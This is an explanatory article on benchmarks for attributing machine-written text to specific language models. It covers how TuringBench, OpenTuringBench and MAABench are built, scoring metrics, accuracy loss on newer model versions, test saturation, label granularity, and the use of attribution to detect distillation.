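# Keeping benchmarks for attributing text to language models current and comparable

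## What source attribution is and what its benchmarks contain

Source attribution is the task of deciding which language model wrote a given text. An attribution method takes the text and a list of possible authors, called the candidate set, and picks one. The candidates may be specific model versions, such as GPT-3, or model families, such as GPT or Claude, each made up of the successive versions that one developer releases under one name. Researchers test a method on a benchmark, a collection of texts whose authors are known because its builders had the models write them. These models are called the benchmark's generators.

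People usually want attribution in order to assign responsibility. In *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, a survey of the field, Huang, Chen and Shu (2024) point out that a harmful, misleading or illegal text must be traced to a particular model before legal duties can attach to anyone. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) add a second use, which is finding out whether one model learned from the output of another (distillation). They tested their own attribution method on six distilled models whose teachers are publicly known. For every model, the method identified the correct teacher family, attributing between 63% and 94% of the model's texts to it.

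### Detection, attribution, verification

People often confuse detection, source attribution and authorship verification. Detection means deciding whether a human or a machine wrote a text. Source attribution means identifying which machine wrote it. Authorship verification means comparing a disputed text with texts known to be by one author, to decide whether that author also wrote the disputed one.

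Source attribution means choosing the author of a text from a list of candidates. The true author is always on the list in a closed set but may be missing in an open set, in which case the method must detect the absence. Closed sets are convenient for experiments, but in practice there are many possible sources. *OpenTuringBench* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) reports more than 170,000 openly available text-generating models on Hugging Face alone in early 2025. *The Two Paradigms of LLM Detection* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that attribution among human authors typically works very well with fewer than 20 candidates and deteriorates as the list grows.

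Verification means deciding whether one particular author wrote a text, without a list of other candidates. Samples of that author's writing are available, but nobody can collect a representative sample of everyone else's. Bevendorff and colleagues argue that detection is a problem of this kind, although most researchers build detectors as if it were attribution between two authors called "human" and "machine". For example, a classifier trained to tell the writer Anna from a language model must assign a text by Ben, whose writing it has never seen, to one or the other. If the text is assigned to the model, it is wrongly labeled as machine-written. The builders can add Ben to the training data, but the same problem remains for every other unseen writer. The argument applies mainly to the human class, since builders can generate as many machine texts as they like. It also applies to source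 attribution because many attribution benchmarks include "human" as a candidate.

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to its task. In 2024, PAN, a series of competitions in text forensics, ran a task called authorship verification. Entrants received two texts, one by a human and one by a model, and had to say which was which (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024, *"Voight-Kampff" Generative AI Authorship Verification*). A year later, they received a single text and had to decide whether a human or an AI wrote it (PAN, 2025, *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025*). Both tasks are detection, but the 2024 version gave entrants a large hint by telling them that a model wrote exactly one text in each pair.

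Success at one task does not carry over to another. In a benchmark named MAABench, Ko and colleagues tested four trained methods on text from newer versions of the models used in training. The methods still separated machine from human text almost perfectly, but they identified the correct model family for only 70 to 72% of the machine texts.

### TuringBench, part by part

Uchendu, Ma and colleagues (2021) presented *TURINGBENCH*, which they describe as the first benchmark for attributing text among humans and language models. It is no longer current, but benchmarks still have the same parts, which are easiest to follow in the order its builders put them together.

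TuringBench took its human writing from about 130,000 news articles of 200 to 500 words, mostly on politics, collected from CNN, the Washington Post and the data-sharing site Kaggle, and used 10,000 of them. These seed texts form the human class and supply the material for prompting the models. Their date matters because the builders must be confident that a human wrote them. Huang and colleagues recommend human texts from before language models came into wide use, with the releases of GPT-3 in June 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022 as landmarks. The TuringBench articles date from 2014 to 2020.

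Each generator then received the title of every article and a target length, and generated its own article for each title. Conditions differed slightly between models. CTRL takes a code for the type of text and received the one for news, while PPLM steers its output with a word list and received the one for politics.

The generators were 19 models of ten designs, ranging from 82 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Five were variants of GPT-2, and three were different sizes of Grover, a news-writing model. Each model generated 10,000 articles, which brought the total to about 200,000 texts, including the human articles. Most models took one to three days to generate their articles, and the slowest took about 25 days.

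A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and its decoding settings determine how it picks one. The best-known setting is temperature. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely word; at higher values, it picks less likely words more often. Uchendu and colleagues list the code they ran for each generator but not the temperatures, which can affect attribution scores. La Cava and Tagarelli later trained attribution methods on text that their own generators wrote at a temperature of 0.01. When the same generators wrote new text from the same test headlines at 1.0, the best score fell from 0.997 to 0.886.

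The team then filtered the texts, because the raw output of these older models contained marks that made the generators too easy to recognise. Some models, pushed to fill 400 words, repeated one word over and over or repeated its last letter many times. Others left stray end-of-text markers, and a few wrote "CNN" constantly. The team deleted the markers, the repetitions, every word of more than 20 characters and every "CNN", which left 168,612 texts. Differences like these are artifacts, which come from how a dataset was put together rather than from who wrote the text, and a filter removes only those that somebody has noticed.

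Each text is labeled with its author. TuringBench has 20 labels, one for humans and one for each of the 19 generators, with 8,121 to 8,854 texts per label. Its "Authorship Attribution" task is to choose among all 20 labels, so random guessing is right 5% of the time. Its "Turing Test" task is detection, split into 19 separate tests that each compare human text with one generator's text.

The builders divided the texts into a training set (70%), a validation set for tuning (10%) and a test set (20%). They put all the texts from the same title in the same set, to keep methods from benefiting from subjects already in their training data. They also cut the test articles in half for detection, which made that task harder, but kept the full text for attribution.

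The last part of the benchmark is its metric. The project's website had a public leaderboard that ranked methods by F1, a score explained below. Anyone could download the texts, but to appear on the leaderboard, contributors had to submit their code or trained model for private testing. The team tried ten attribution methods. The best, with an F1 of 0.81, was RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model that they trained further on the TuringBench texts.

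### What the scores mean

Accuracy is the share of texts for which a method gives the right label. It can be high even when the method fails on a rare label, so attribution papers usually report F1 as well. For the label "Claude", precision (P) is the share of texts assigned to Claude that Claude wrote, and recall (R) is the share of Claude's texts that the method assigned to Claude. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), which is low whenever either P or R is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all labels, so a label with 50 texts counts as much as one with 5,000.

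La Cava and Tagarelli use a weighted average, in which each label counts in proportion to its number of texts. Uchendu and colleagues do not say which average they use, but their recall figures differ from their accuracy figures, and weighted recall would equal accuracy. The choice makes little difference when labels have similar numbers of texts, as they do in both benchmarks.

Detection has its own measures. A detector typically gives each text a score, and its user sets a threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. Suppose a test has 500 machine texts and 1,000 human ones, and the detector flags 400 of the machine texts and 20 of the human ones. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine texts it flags, here 400/500, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts it flags, here 20/1,000, or 2%. With a lower threshold, it might flag 450 machine texts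 and 90 human ones, for a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 9%. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that the detector scores a random machine text above a random human one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

These numbers also depend on how much the test texts differ from the training texts. An in-distribution test, such as TuringBench's attribution task, uses the same generators, subjects and prompts as the training data. A domain-shift test uses kinds of writing that were absent from training, such as patents when the training data was news. A version-shift test uses the output of later versions of the same model families. MAABench tests attribution under both shifts. *WaveDetect* (2026) describes EvoBench, which does something similar for detection with dated releases of GPT, Claude and Gemini.

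The labels for these shifts are imprecise, and two papers that both report results "out of distribution" may have tested quite different things. The domain-shift test in MAABench changes both the kind of writing and the standing instructions to the generators, so either change could cause a drop in the score. *MultiGhostBench* (2026), a collection of 928 machine-written books, adds a shift in language.

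### Currency and comparability

A benchmark is current if it still represents the models people use, and comparable if its scores measure the same thing as the scores a reader wants to compare them with. A frozen test set, which never changes after release, keeps scores comparable but can become outdated. A new method's score on TuringBench can be compared with RoBERTa's 0.81, but it measures how well the method tells apart older models such as GPT-2 and Grover.

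La Cava and Tagarelli set out to cure the first problem. They called TuringBench's models "quite outdated" and built OpenTuringBench from newer ones. Hardly anything else stayed the same:

| | TuringBench (2021) | OpenTuringBench (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | 19, from GPT-1 to GPT-3 | 7 open models from late 2023 and 2024 |
| Labels, with human | 20 | 8 |
| Accuracy by guessing | 5% | 12.5% |
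| Seed texts | mostly political news | HuffPost news in 42 categories |
| Prompt | title | headline, category, date, and instructions to write as a journalist |
| Temperature | not reported | 0.01 |
| Mean words per text, by generator | 101 to 416 | 342 to 585 |
| Training texts per label | about 5,900 | about 33,000 |
| Attribution F1 of the OpenAI detector | 0.774 | 0.990 |

The last row covers the only method that appears in both sets of attribution results, a RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI trained to detect GPT-2 output and that each team retrained on its own texts. Its F1 is 0.216 higher on the newer models, but this doesn't show that newer models are easier to tell apart. A shorter list of candidates, more training data or longer texts would also raise F1, and the published figures don't show how much of the gap is due to each. The scores therefore can't test Uchendu and colleagues'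 prediction that attribution would get harder as models improved.

Temperature alone could explain much of the difference between the detector's scores on the two benchmarks. When the generators responded again to OpenTuringBench headlines at temperature 1.0, the same detector scored 0.783 on the new text, almost exactly its old TuringBench result. This comparison isn't clean either, because the detector had trained only on text generated at temperature 0.01.

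Comparisons within OpenTuringBench are sound because La Cava and Tagarelli trained and tested eleven attribution methods on the same texts. The other nine attribution results from 2021 have no counterpart there, and linking them to the new set would require running all nine methods again. Huang and colleagues ask for benchmarks that regularly add new models and allow fair comparison between methods, but they do not discuss how adding models interferes with fair comparison. OpenTuringBench used models that were public in late 2024, so replacing it will create the same problem.

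## How new models and new methods make a test set out of date

A fixed test set can lose its value as models and methods change. Developers release new models whose writing differs from the texts in the set, so a good score no longer shows that a method works on current text. Researchers also improve their methods until the best ones label nearly every text correctly and the set can no longer rank them, which is called saturation. A test set can be saturated when it is released or still be hard years later.

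### How old the generators are

In *M4*, Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) called the two-year-old TuringBench outdated because its most advanced model was GPT-3. They warned that any dataset of this kind, including their own, could become outdated just as quickly.

Later attribution benchmarks used newer models, but none in the table below includes the strongest public models of early December 2026, which are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The table includes GhostWriteBench, a collection of 325 books by ten models, which *Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced. It also includes DetectRL, a 2024 detection benchmark whose texts *kNNProxy* (2026) uses to test attribution among four models.

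| Benchmark | Published | Newest generators | Successors public by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuringBench | 2021 | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| DetectRL | 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Instant, PaLM 2, Llama 2 (2023) | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4, Llama 4 |
| OpenTuringBench | April 2025 | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 (2024) | Llama 4, Qwen3.5 |
| GhostWriteBench | March 2026 | GPT-5.1 (2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra |
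| MultiGhostBench | September 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| MAABench | October 2026 | GPT-5.6-terra, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash (2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 |

MAABench used models from the year it came out, but all three of the models listed had successors within about two months. Some delay is unavoidable, because generating, cleaning and testing the texts takes months. *MultiGhostBench*, for example, gives its generation costs at April 2026 prices and appeared in September.

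Researchers may call a benchmark outdated because of the models it leaves out, as well as because of its age. Shetty and colleagues count OpenTuringBench among the benchmarks without frontier models, although it was less than a year old at the time. Its generators were recent but small, with 4 to 11 billion parameters. A benchmark of small open models is a fair guide to what people generate on their own machines but a poor guide to text from the largest commercial models, so whether the omission matters depends on which text a user expects to see.

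### Attribution across versions: MAABench

To measure how much accuracy a method loses on newer models, researchers have to train it on old versions and test it on new ones, because the age of a test set doesn't show the size of the loss. MAABench was the first attribution benchmark to include such a test. Ko and colleagues took four versions from each of five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama), trained methods on the oldest version in each family and tested them on the other three. For GPT, they trained on GPT-5 and tested on GPT-5.2, 5.4 and 5.6-terra. The other training versions were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the January 2025 release of Mistral Small and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

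The candidate set is the five families, without humans, so guessing is right 20% of the time. Each family supplied about 30,000 training texts in four kinds of writing: news, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews. There are four tests:

- The in-distribution test has 9,985 texts from the training versions, in the same four kinds of writing.
- The domain-shift test has 7,470 patent abstracts and forum questions from the training versions.
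- The version-shift test has 29,700 texts from the newer versions, in the original four kinds of writing.
- The joint test has 21,615 patent abstracts and forum questions from the newer versions.

The in-distribution and version-shift tests use the same prompts, apart from a few removed by filtering, so a difference between their scores comes almost entirely from the change of version. This is a much cleaner comparison than the one between TuringBench and OpenTuringBench.

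The table gives accuracy in percent. ATLAS is Ko and colleagues' own method. The next four methods also train a language model on the benchmark's texts, while Sniffer feeds word probabilities from four unmodified language models into a small classifier.

| Method | In-distribution | Domain shift | Version shift | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 99.7 | 98.0 | 84.3 | 74.3 |
| Idiosyncrasies | 99.6 | 95.0 | 72.0 | 65.3 |
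| DA-MTL | 99.6 | 95.3 | 71.1 | 65.0 |
| DeTeCtive | 99.5 | 94.7 | 70.6 | 63.3 |
| OTBDetector | 99.5 | 94.9 | 70.2 | 63.5 |
| Sniffer | 76.0 | 64.5 | 52.0 | 47.6 |

DA-MTL's error rate rose from about 1 text in 240 to 29 in 100 when it was tested on text from new versions of the language models. New kinds of writing and the new standing instructions that came with them together lowered its score by only about 4 points, so neither did much harm unless their effects partly cancelled out.

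When domain shift and version shift occur together, performance drops by more than the sum of their separate effects. ATLAS lost 1.8 points to domain shift and 15.4 to version shift, about 17 in total, but more than 25 when both changed. In practice both usually change, because a method in use will encounter new models writing kinds of text that its builders didn't anticipate.

Ko and colleagues also reported the version-shift results for ATLAS and OTBDetector by release. Both methods lost accuracy as the releases moved further from the training version. ATLAS was more accurate on every release except GPT-5.6-terra, the newest GPT model, where the two methods were within 1.5 points of each other. The 84.3% averages over near and distant releases, so adding an even newer release to each family would probably lower it.

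The time between versions also varies. Going by the dates in their names, Mistral's three test versions came out two, five and fourteen months after the training version. So MAABench can show that attribution gets worse with each release, but not how much worse it gets per month.

The errors were skewed towards Claude. ATLAS attributed 32.5% of the Gemini texts and 13.7% of the GPT texts to Claude on version shift, and 52.5% and 24.2% on the joint test. It still recognised more than 92% of Claude's own texts. But because the families have equal numbers of texts, at most 57% of the texts it labelled "Claude" on the joint test could be Claude's, even if it had recognised every Claude text. Anyone using the method to assign responsibility would often blame the wrong company, usually Claude's developer.

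More training text from the old versions only partly makes up for version shift. When Ko and colleagues raised the number of training texts per family from 1,000 to about 30,000, DA-MTL's accuracy on version shift rose from 59.8% to 72.8%. ATLAS reached 80.1% with 1,000 texts per family and 84.4% with the full set.

Changing a model's size seems to matter far less than changing its version. One of OpenTuringBench's tests replaces the small Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with ones of about 70 billion parameters from the same releases. Ko and colleagues ran the same five trained methods on it, and four of them stayed above 99%. Only two of the seven candidate models had changed, but even if all the errors were on those two models' texts, the four methods misattributed no more than about 3% of them. Models released together may share much of their training data and tuning, which would make their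 writing similar at any size.

### How ATLAS works

The four competing trained methods learn to predict the family directly from the text. They can rely on anything that happens to separate the five training versions, including writing patterns that are absent from the next release. ATLAS instead learns what each family's writing looks like and picks the family that best explains a new text.

The method starts from Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model whose parameters stay fixed. For each family of models, Ko and colleagues train a small add-on, partly shared between families and partly specific to one. Together, the add-ons amount to 0.33% of the model's size. Each add-on is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in texts from its own family, such as GPT or Claude. The training never rewards the method for naming the right family.

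To attribute a text, ATLAS runs it through the model once with each add-on and records the probability that each gives to every token. The obvious next step would be to average the logarithms of these probabilities and choose the family with the highest average. The trouble is that a few very surprising tokens can then outweigh the rest of the text. ATLAS limits their influence by giving family *k* a score for each token:

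r_k = product over all rivals j of min(p_k / p_j, 1)^(1/T)

Here p_k is the token's probability with family *k*'s add-on, and p_j is its probability with rival family *j*'s. The score is 1 if no rival's add-on gave the token a higher probability, and falls towards 0 if rivals' add-ons gave it a much higher one. T softens the comparison and is unrelated to the temperature of the model that wrote the text. ATLAS averages the scores over all tokens and over T = 1, 2, 4 and 8, then picks the family with the highest average.

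Suppose, for example, that GPT and Claude are the only candidates for a text of 100 tokens. The GPT add-on gives 99 of the tokens a probability 1.05 times as high as the Claude add-on does. The remaining token belongs to a phrase that GPT has only recently started using, and the Claude add-on gives it 5,000 times the probability that the GPT add-on does. In logarithms, GPT leads by 99 × ln 1.05, or about 4.8, on the 99 tokens and trails by ln 5,000, or about 8.5, on the other, so Claude has the higher plain average and is chosen. With clipping and T = 1, GPT averages about 0.99 and Claude about 0.95, so GPT is chosen.

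A new release creates version shift. In the ablation with 10,000 training texts per family, clipping raised ATLAS's accuracy from 78.2% to 82.8% on version shift and from 67.0% to 72.1% on the joint test.

### Detection on the same texts

Ko and colleagues also trained the five methods for detection, using MAABench's human texts as the second class. The new versions made almost no difference to detection. All five methods had an AUROC of at least 0.999 in-distribution and at least 0.998 on version shift. On the joint test, they scored between 0.968 and 0.998.

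These figures can't be subtracted from the attribution scores because a fall of 0.01 in AUROC has no fixed equivalent in accuracy.

The true positive rate is more comparable to attribution accuracy, since both are shares of texts. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, DA-MTL detected 99.97% of the machine texts from newer versions. When trained for attribution, it named the right model family for 71% of them.

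Much of this gap exists because attribution and detection count different things as errors. Mistaking a newer Gemini text for Claude's is an error in attribution, but a detector only has to label the text machine-written. All of ATLAS's confusions between Gemini, GPT and Claude would be correct answers in detection.

Models also resemble each other more than they resemble people, so a smaller change in style is enough to make a text from one family look like another's. On OpenTuringBench, La Cava and Tagarelli found that the methods they tested based on simple word statistics consistently had F1 scores above 0.9 at detection, but the best reached only 0.343 at attribution. They explain the gap by patterns that clearly separate human from machine text but only faintly separate one model's text from another's.

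Detection also has one class, human text, that doesn't get new releases. The version-shift test in MAABench reuses the human texts from the in-distribution test, so only the machine-generated texts are new. In attribution, all five classes change at once, and they can become more alike. These explanations are consistent with the results, but MAABench has no test that would distinguish between them.

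The result also depends on training. Ko and colleagues ran Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars without training them on MAABench. Both started with a much lower AUROC, and it did fall on version shift, from 0.66 to 0.58 for Fast-DetectGPT and from 0.71 to 0.63 for Binoculars.

### Detectors on dated releases

*EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of version shift in detection, deals mainly with ready-made detectors. It tested 14 detectors on 29 versions from seven model families. For each version, it used 150 machine texts and 150 human texts in each of five kinds of writing: news, stories, biomedical answers, social media posts and peer reviews. Some versions were official updates, such as the successive releases of GPT-4o. Others were versions of Llama 2 that outside developers had modified by further training or by pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller.

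The best-known result concerns Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that runs a text through a separate language model and compares the probability of the text's words with the probability of the words the model would have generated. Machine text usually scores higher than human text. Yu and colleagues did the scoring with two models from 2021, which were already old when the first text in the benchmark was generated.

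Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC fell from 0.91 on text from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to 0.65 on text from Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024). The drop was much smaller on stories (1.00 to 0.92) than on peer reviews (0.94 to 0.46) or social media posts (0.75 to 0.39). An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector usually rated the human text as more machine-like than Claude's.

The performance of RADAR, a detector trained to withstand paraphrasing, hardly changed on the same pair of models. The table compares the two detectors on the first and last dated releases of four model families, and on three generations of Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model.

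| Generator | Releases compared | Fast-DetectGPT AUROC | RADAR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | March to October 2024 | 0.91 → 0.65 | 0.84 → 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet | February to October 2024 | 0.85 → 0.76 | 0.80 → 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | May to November 2024 | 0.80 → 0.73 | 0.79 → 0.75 |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 to April 2024 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.83 → 0.76 |
| Qwen 7B | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.71 → 0.73 |

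Yu and colleagues conclude that more advanced models in a family are harder to detect and that all 14 detectors struggle with change. The first conclusion is too simple, because both detectors did slightly better on newer Qwen models, and Fast-DetectGPT did slightly better on the June 2024 version of Claude Sonnet than on the February one, though its performance dropped on the October version. The Llama 3 results are harder to interpret because the newer versions also differ in size.

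Chance doesn't explain the large drops. Yu and colleagues had three models generate their texts a second time, and Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC changed by about 0.01 at most. That is much smaller than the drop on Claude Haiku, but as large as the change on GPT-4.

The haiku figure is the one to quote with care, because it shows how badly one detector can fail on one update, not what a typical update does. Changes made by outside developers can hurt detection even more. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.95 on the chat version of Llama 2 and 0.61 on a pruned version with 1.3 billion parameters.

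An earlier check found almost no ageing. Wang and colleagues trained a detector on answers that ChatGPT gave to Reddit questions in March 2023, then put the same questions to ChatGPT in September with the same prompts. The detector caught 99.8% of the September answers, with an F1 of 99.4%.

Detection worked less well in the reverse direction. A detector trained on the September answers caught all of the September test answers but only 92% of the March ones. Replacing old training text with new can therefore make a detector miss more text from old models, which stays in circulation.

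The ChatGPT check covers six months, one product, one detector and one kind of writing, so it can't outweigh EvoBench on its own. But it agrees with the detection results on MAABench. In both, the researchers trained the detector on an earlier version of the same generator, with the same kinds of prompts, whereas most of the detectors in EvoBench were ready-made and were tested on unfamiliar subjects and generators as well as new versions.

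Yu and colleagues similarly added text from the first version of a model family to the training data of a detector called Text Fluoroscopy. Its AUROC rose from about 0.81 to about 0.86 on later versions of GPT-4, but by only about 0.01 on later versions of GPT-4o. Training on text from an earlier version helps, but the size of the gain is evidently not dependable.

### Families that were not on the list

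An attribution method can still correctly label text from a new version of a known model family, because that family is already in the candidate set. Text from a new family has no correct label in the set, so the method has to leave it unattributed, usually by applying a confidence threshold.

Shetty and colleagues left out each of GhostWriteBench's ten models in turn, training on the other nine and testing on books by the missing one. The scores of strong existing methods dropped by as much as 70% even with at least ten training books per model, and by as much as 90% with three to five.

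More training text from known models can make a classifier worse at handling unseen ones. *MultiGhostBench* repeats the experiment with five models and six languages. With more training books, its classifier built on the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa became worse at handling unseen models in English, Italian and Chinese. The classifier probably became overconfident, fitting the known authors so closely that it assigned text from unseen models to one of them instead of rejecting it. A simpler method that counts short sequences of letters and words improved with the same extra data and did best on unseen models in five of the six languages.

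Detection has a similar problem. In the M4 experiments, detectors trained on one generator often failed on another. They did worst when one of the two was BLOOMz, an open model tuned mainly on standard language-processing tasks. Most accuracies in those pairings were 50% or lower, no better than guessing. Switching to a different kind of model hurt performance far more than six months of updates to ChatGPT had.

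### When methods use up a test

The main attribution test in OpenTuringBench was saturated from the start. OTBDetector, the method La Cava and Tagarelli proposed, tied with DeTeCtive for the top F1 of 0.997.

Ko and colleagues reran that test in 2026 without the human class. DA-MTL came first with 99.87%, DeTeCtive second with 99.83% and ATLAS third with 99.80%. The gap between first and third is about 20 texts out of roughly 29,000. Someone choosing a method by the main test would have picked DA-MTL, although ATLAS came first on every other test in the benchmark. On essays, a kind of writing absent from the training data, ATLAS raised the best score from 62% to 96%.

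MAABench's own in-distribution test has the same weakness. Ko and colleagues trained the leading methods three times each from different random starting points. The best run of Idiosyncrasies scored 99.69% and the worst run of ATLAS 99.68%, so chance in training could reverse their order. But ATLAS led by 12 points on version shift.

Saturation can also hide which techniques work. Clipping raised ATLAS's accuracy by nearly 5 points on the version-shift test, but the variants with and without it scored within 0.7 points of each other on the in-distribution and domain-shift tests. A researcher who had only those two tests would have had little reason to keep clipping.

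Whether a test is saturated depends on the methods and on how much training text they get. *MultiGhostBench* reports that the best methods score perfectly or nearly perfectly in several languages when trained on 10 to 30 books per model, but that differences are clearer with one to five. Its test sets are small, at 52 to 61 books per language, so a perfect score means less than it would on thousands of texts.

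DetectRL, an older test, may leave less room for improvement than *kNNProxy*'s results suggest. *kNNProxy* reached an average accuracy of 0.84 on the test's four models from 2023, with 0.94 for Llama 2 and 0.88 for PaLM 2, but this may reflect the limits of its method more than the difficulty of the test. The method doesn't train a classifier. It stores sample texts from each model, uses them to estimate how likely that model would be to write a new text, and picks the most likely author. On OpenTuringBench, methods without a trained language model also scored far below the ceiling, while methods with one had already reached it.

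The usual response to saturation is a harder test, but a test can be too hard to rank methods. In one of OpenTuringBench's tests, the models continue a text that a human began. The eleven methods that La Cava and Tagarelli compared attributed between 12.5% and 23.8% of these texts correctly, and guessing among the eight labels would give 12.5%. Most scored so close to chance that the test could hardly rank them, just as the main test couldn't rank methods that scored 99%.

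## Which models count as separate authors

When a developer releases a new model, the people maintaining an attribution benchmark can add it as a new author, file its texts under an existing author, or leave it out. MAABench puts Llama 3 and Llama 4 Scout under a single label, "Llama". AIGTBench, a set of social media texts used in *When New Generators Arrive* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2026), instead treats Llama 1, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 as three authors. Mistaking Llama 2 for Llama 3.1 is therefore an error on AIGTBench but would count as correct under MAABench's labels.

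### Version, model or family

| Label | Example | Question it answers | Effect of a new release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Claude Opus 5.5 | Which release wrote this? | Adds an author |
| Model | Claude Opus | Which of the developer's products wrote this? | Adds texts to an old author, unless the product is new |
| Family | Claude | Whose model wrote this? | Adds texts to an old author, unless the family is new |

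Someone who wants to hold a company responsible for a text only needs to know the model family. An investigator trying to reproduce the text, or to find out whether it came from a release the developer has since withdrawn, needs the exact version. The exact version also helps to date a text, which can't be older than the model that wrote it.

Narrower labels are harder to get right. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Frontier models need only one text* by scoring the same answers at three levels. They collected 75 stories, news articles and opinion pieces from each of 34 models, then asked five recent models to name the author of each text without a list of candidates. Their broadest label, the lab, is close to the family but would, for example, group Google's Gemini and Gemma together.

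| Model naming the author | Lab correct (%) | Model correct (%) | Exact version correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9 | 41.0 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7 | 31.6 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8 | 27.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

The last column depends heavily on how long a model has been public. Fable 5.2 named the exact version for 64% of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. The stronger attributors usually named an older model from the same lab instead. An attributor can hardly name a release that came out after its training data was collected, so these results don't show that recent versions write alike.

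Classifiers trained on samples from each version do much better. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced the Idiosyncrasies method tested on MAABench, trained classifiers on 10,000 texts per model. Models within a family were harder to tell apart than families were, but accuracy stayed well above chance. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports a similar gap for a simple classifier, which identified the correct family for 80.4% of texts and the correct model for 49.6%. Part of that gap arises because there are more models than families to choose from.

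A benchmark can support attribution at several levels if it records the exact version that produced each text, because researchers can later group the versions into models or families. They can't recover the versions from a dataset that records only "GPT". MAABench records exact versions, which allowed Ko and colleagues to report family accuracy release by release.

### Fine-tuned models

Grouping versions into families is simple when one company makes all of them, but harder for open models, because anyone can train them further (fine-tuning). Three of the seven machine authors in OpenTuringBench have different developers but belong to the same family by descent. They are Mistral-7B-Instruct; Neural-chat, which Intel fine-tuned from Mistral 7B; and SOLAR, which Upstage built from Mistral 7B's weights.

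Models that share a base can still be told apart by their text. The best methods make almost no errors on OpenTuringBench's main test, so they must rarely confuse these three models. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* also reports 96.8% accuracy at separating the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from the version its developer trained to follow instructions.

Related models still have a lot in common. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) calls their traits "genetic", based on seven trials of detecting whether a person or a machine wrote a text. A detector trained on one model lost little accuracy on another model from the same family, even on unfamiliar subjects, but lost far more on a model from a different family, even on familiar subjects. Sibling models can share the traits that distinguish them from people and still differ from each other in other ways.

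A classifier's ability to separate two models is a poor test of whether they should count as separate authors, because nearly every fine-tuned model would qualify and no benchmark could include them all. The choice has to depend on what users want to know. For example, if a fine-tuned Llama produces an illegal text, a user may want to identify the company that fine-tuned it, Meta as the maker of the base model, or both.

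### Distilled models

A model distilled from another can pick up its teacher's style. Ko and colleagues used ATLAS to correctly identify the teachers of six distilled models, two of which share a base, Qwen3-8B, but had different teachers. ATLAS attributed 93.6% of one model's texts to its teacher, GPT, and 63.3% of the other's to its teacher, Gemini, so the shared base didn't hide the teachers' influence. The experiment can't show whether the base or the teacher influences style more, because the only candidates were GPT, Claude and Gemini, not Qwen.

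Ko and colleagues then gave ATLAS the same three candidates for texts from widely used models, without assuming that any of those models had been distilled. The table shows some of the results in percent. "Fits none" is the share of texts that an unmodified Qwen2.5 model fit at least as well as the versions trained on GPT, Claude or Gemini did. These texts still count towards the shares for the three families.

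| Model | Known teacher | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Fits none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, distilled | GPT | 93.6 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | GPT | 87.3 | 11.9 | 0.8 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, distilled | Gemini | 30.6 | 6.1 | 63.3 | 1.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | – | 14.8 | 85.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | – | 41.5 | 27.8 | 30.6 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | 90.6 | 9.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
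| MiniMax-M2.7-Turbo | – | 6.2 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| MiniMax-M3 | – | 56.4 | 43.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Falcon3-7B-Instruct | – | 40.6 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 68.2 |

ATLAS assigned 85.2% of Kimi-K2.6's texts to Claude and 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT, shares as high as those of the models with known teachers. This resemblance does not establish distillation, because ATLAS could assign texts only to three families, none of them from Kimi's developer, Moonshot. When Desai and colleagues let Fable 5.2 name any lab, it attributed 77% of Kimi-K2.6's texts to Moonshot. That test used different texts and a different attributor, but the result suggests that Kimi-K2.6 has a recognisable style of its own that a three-way choice can't reveal.

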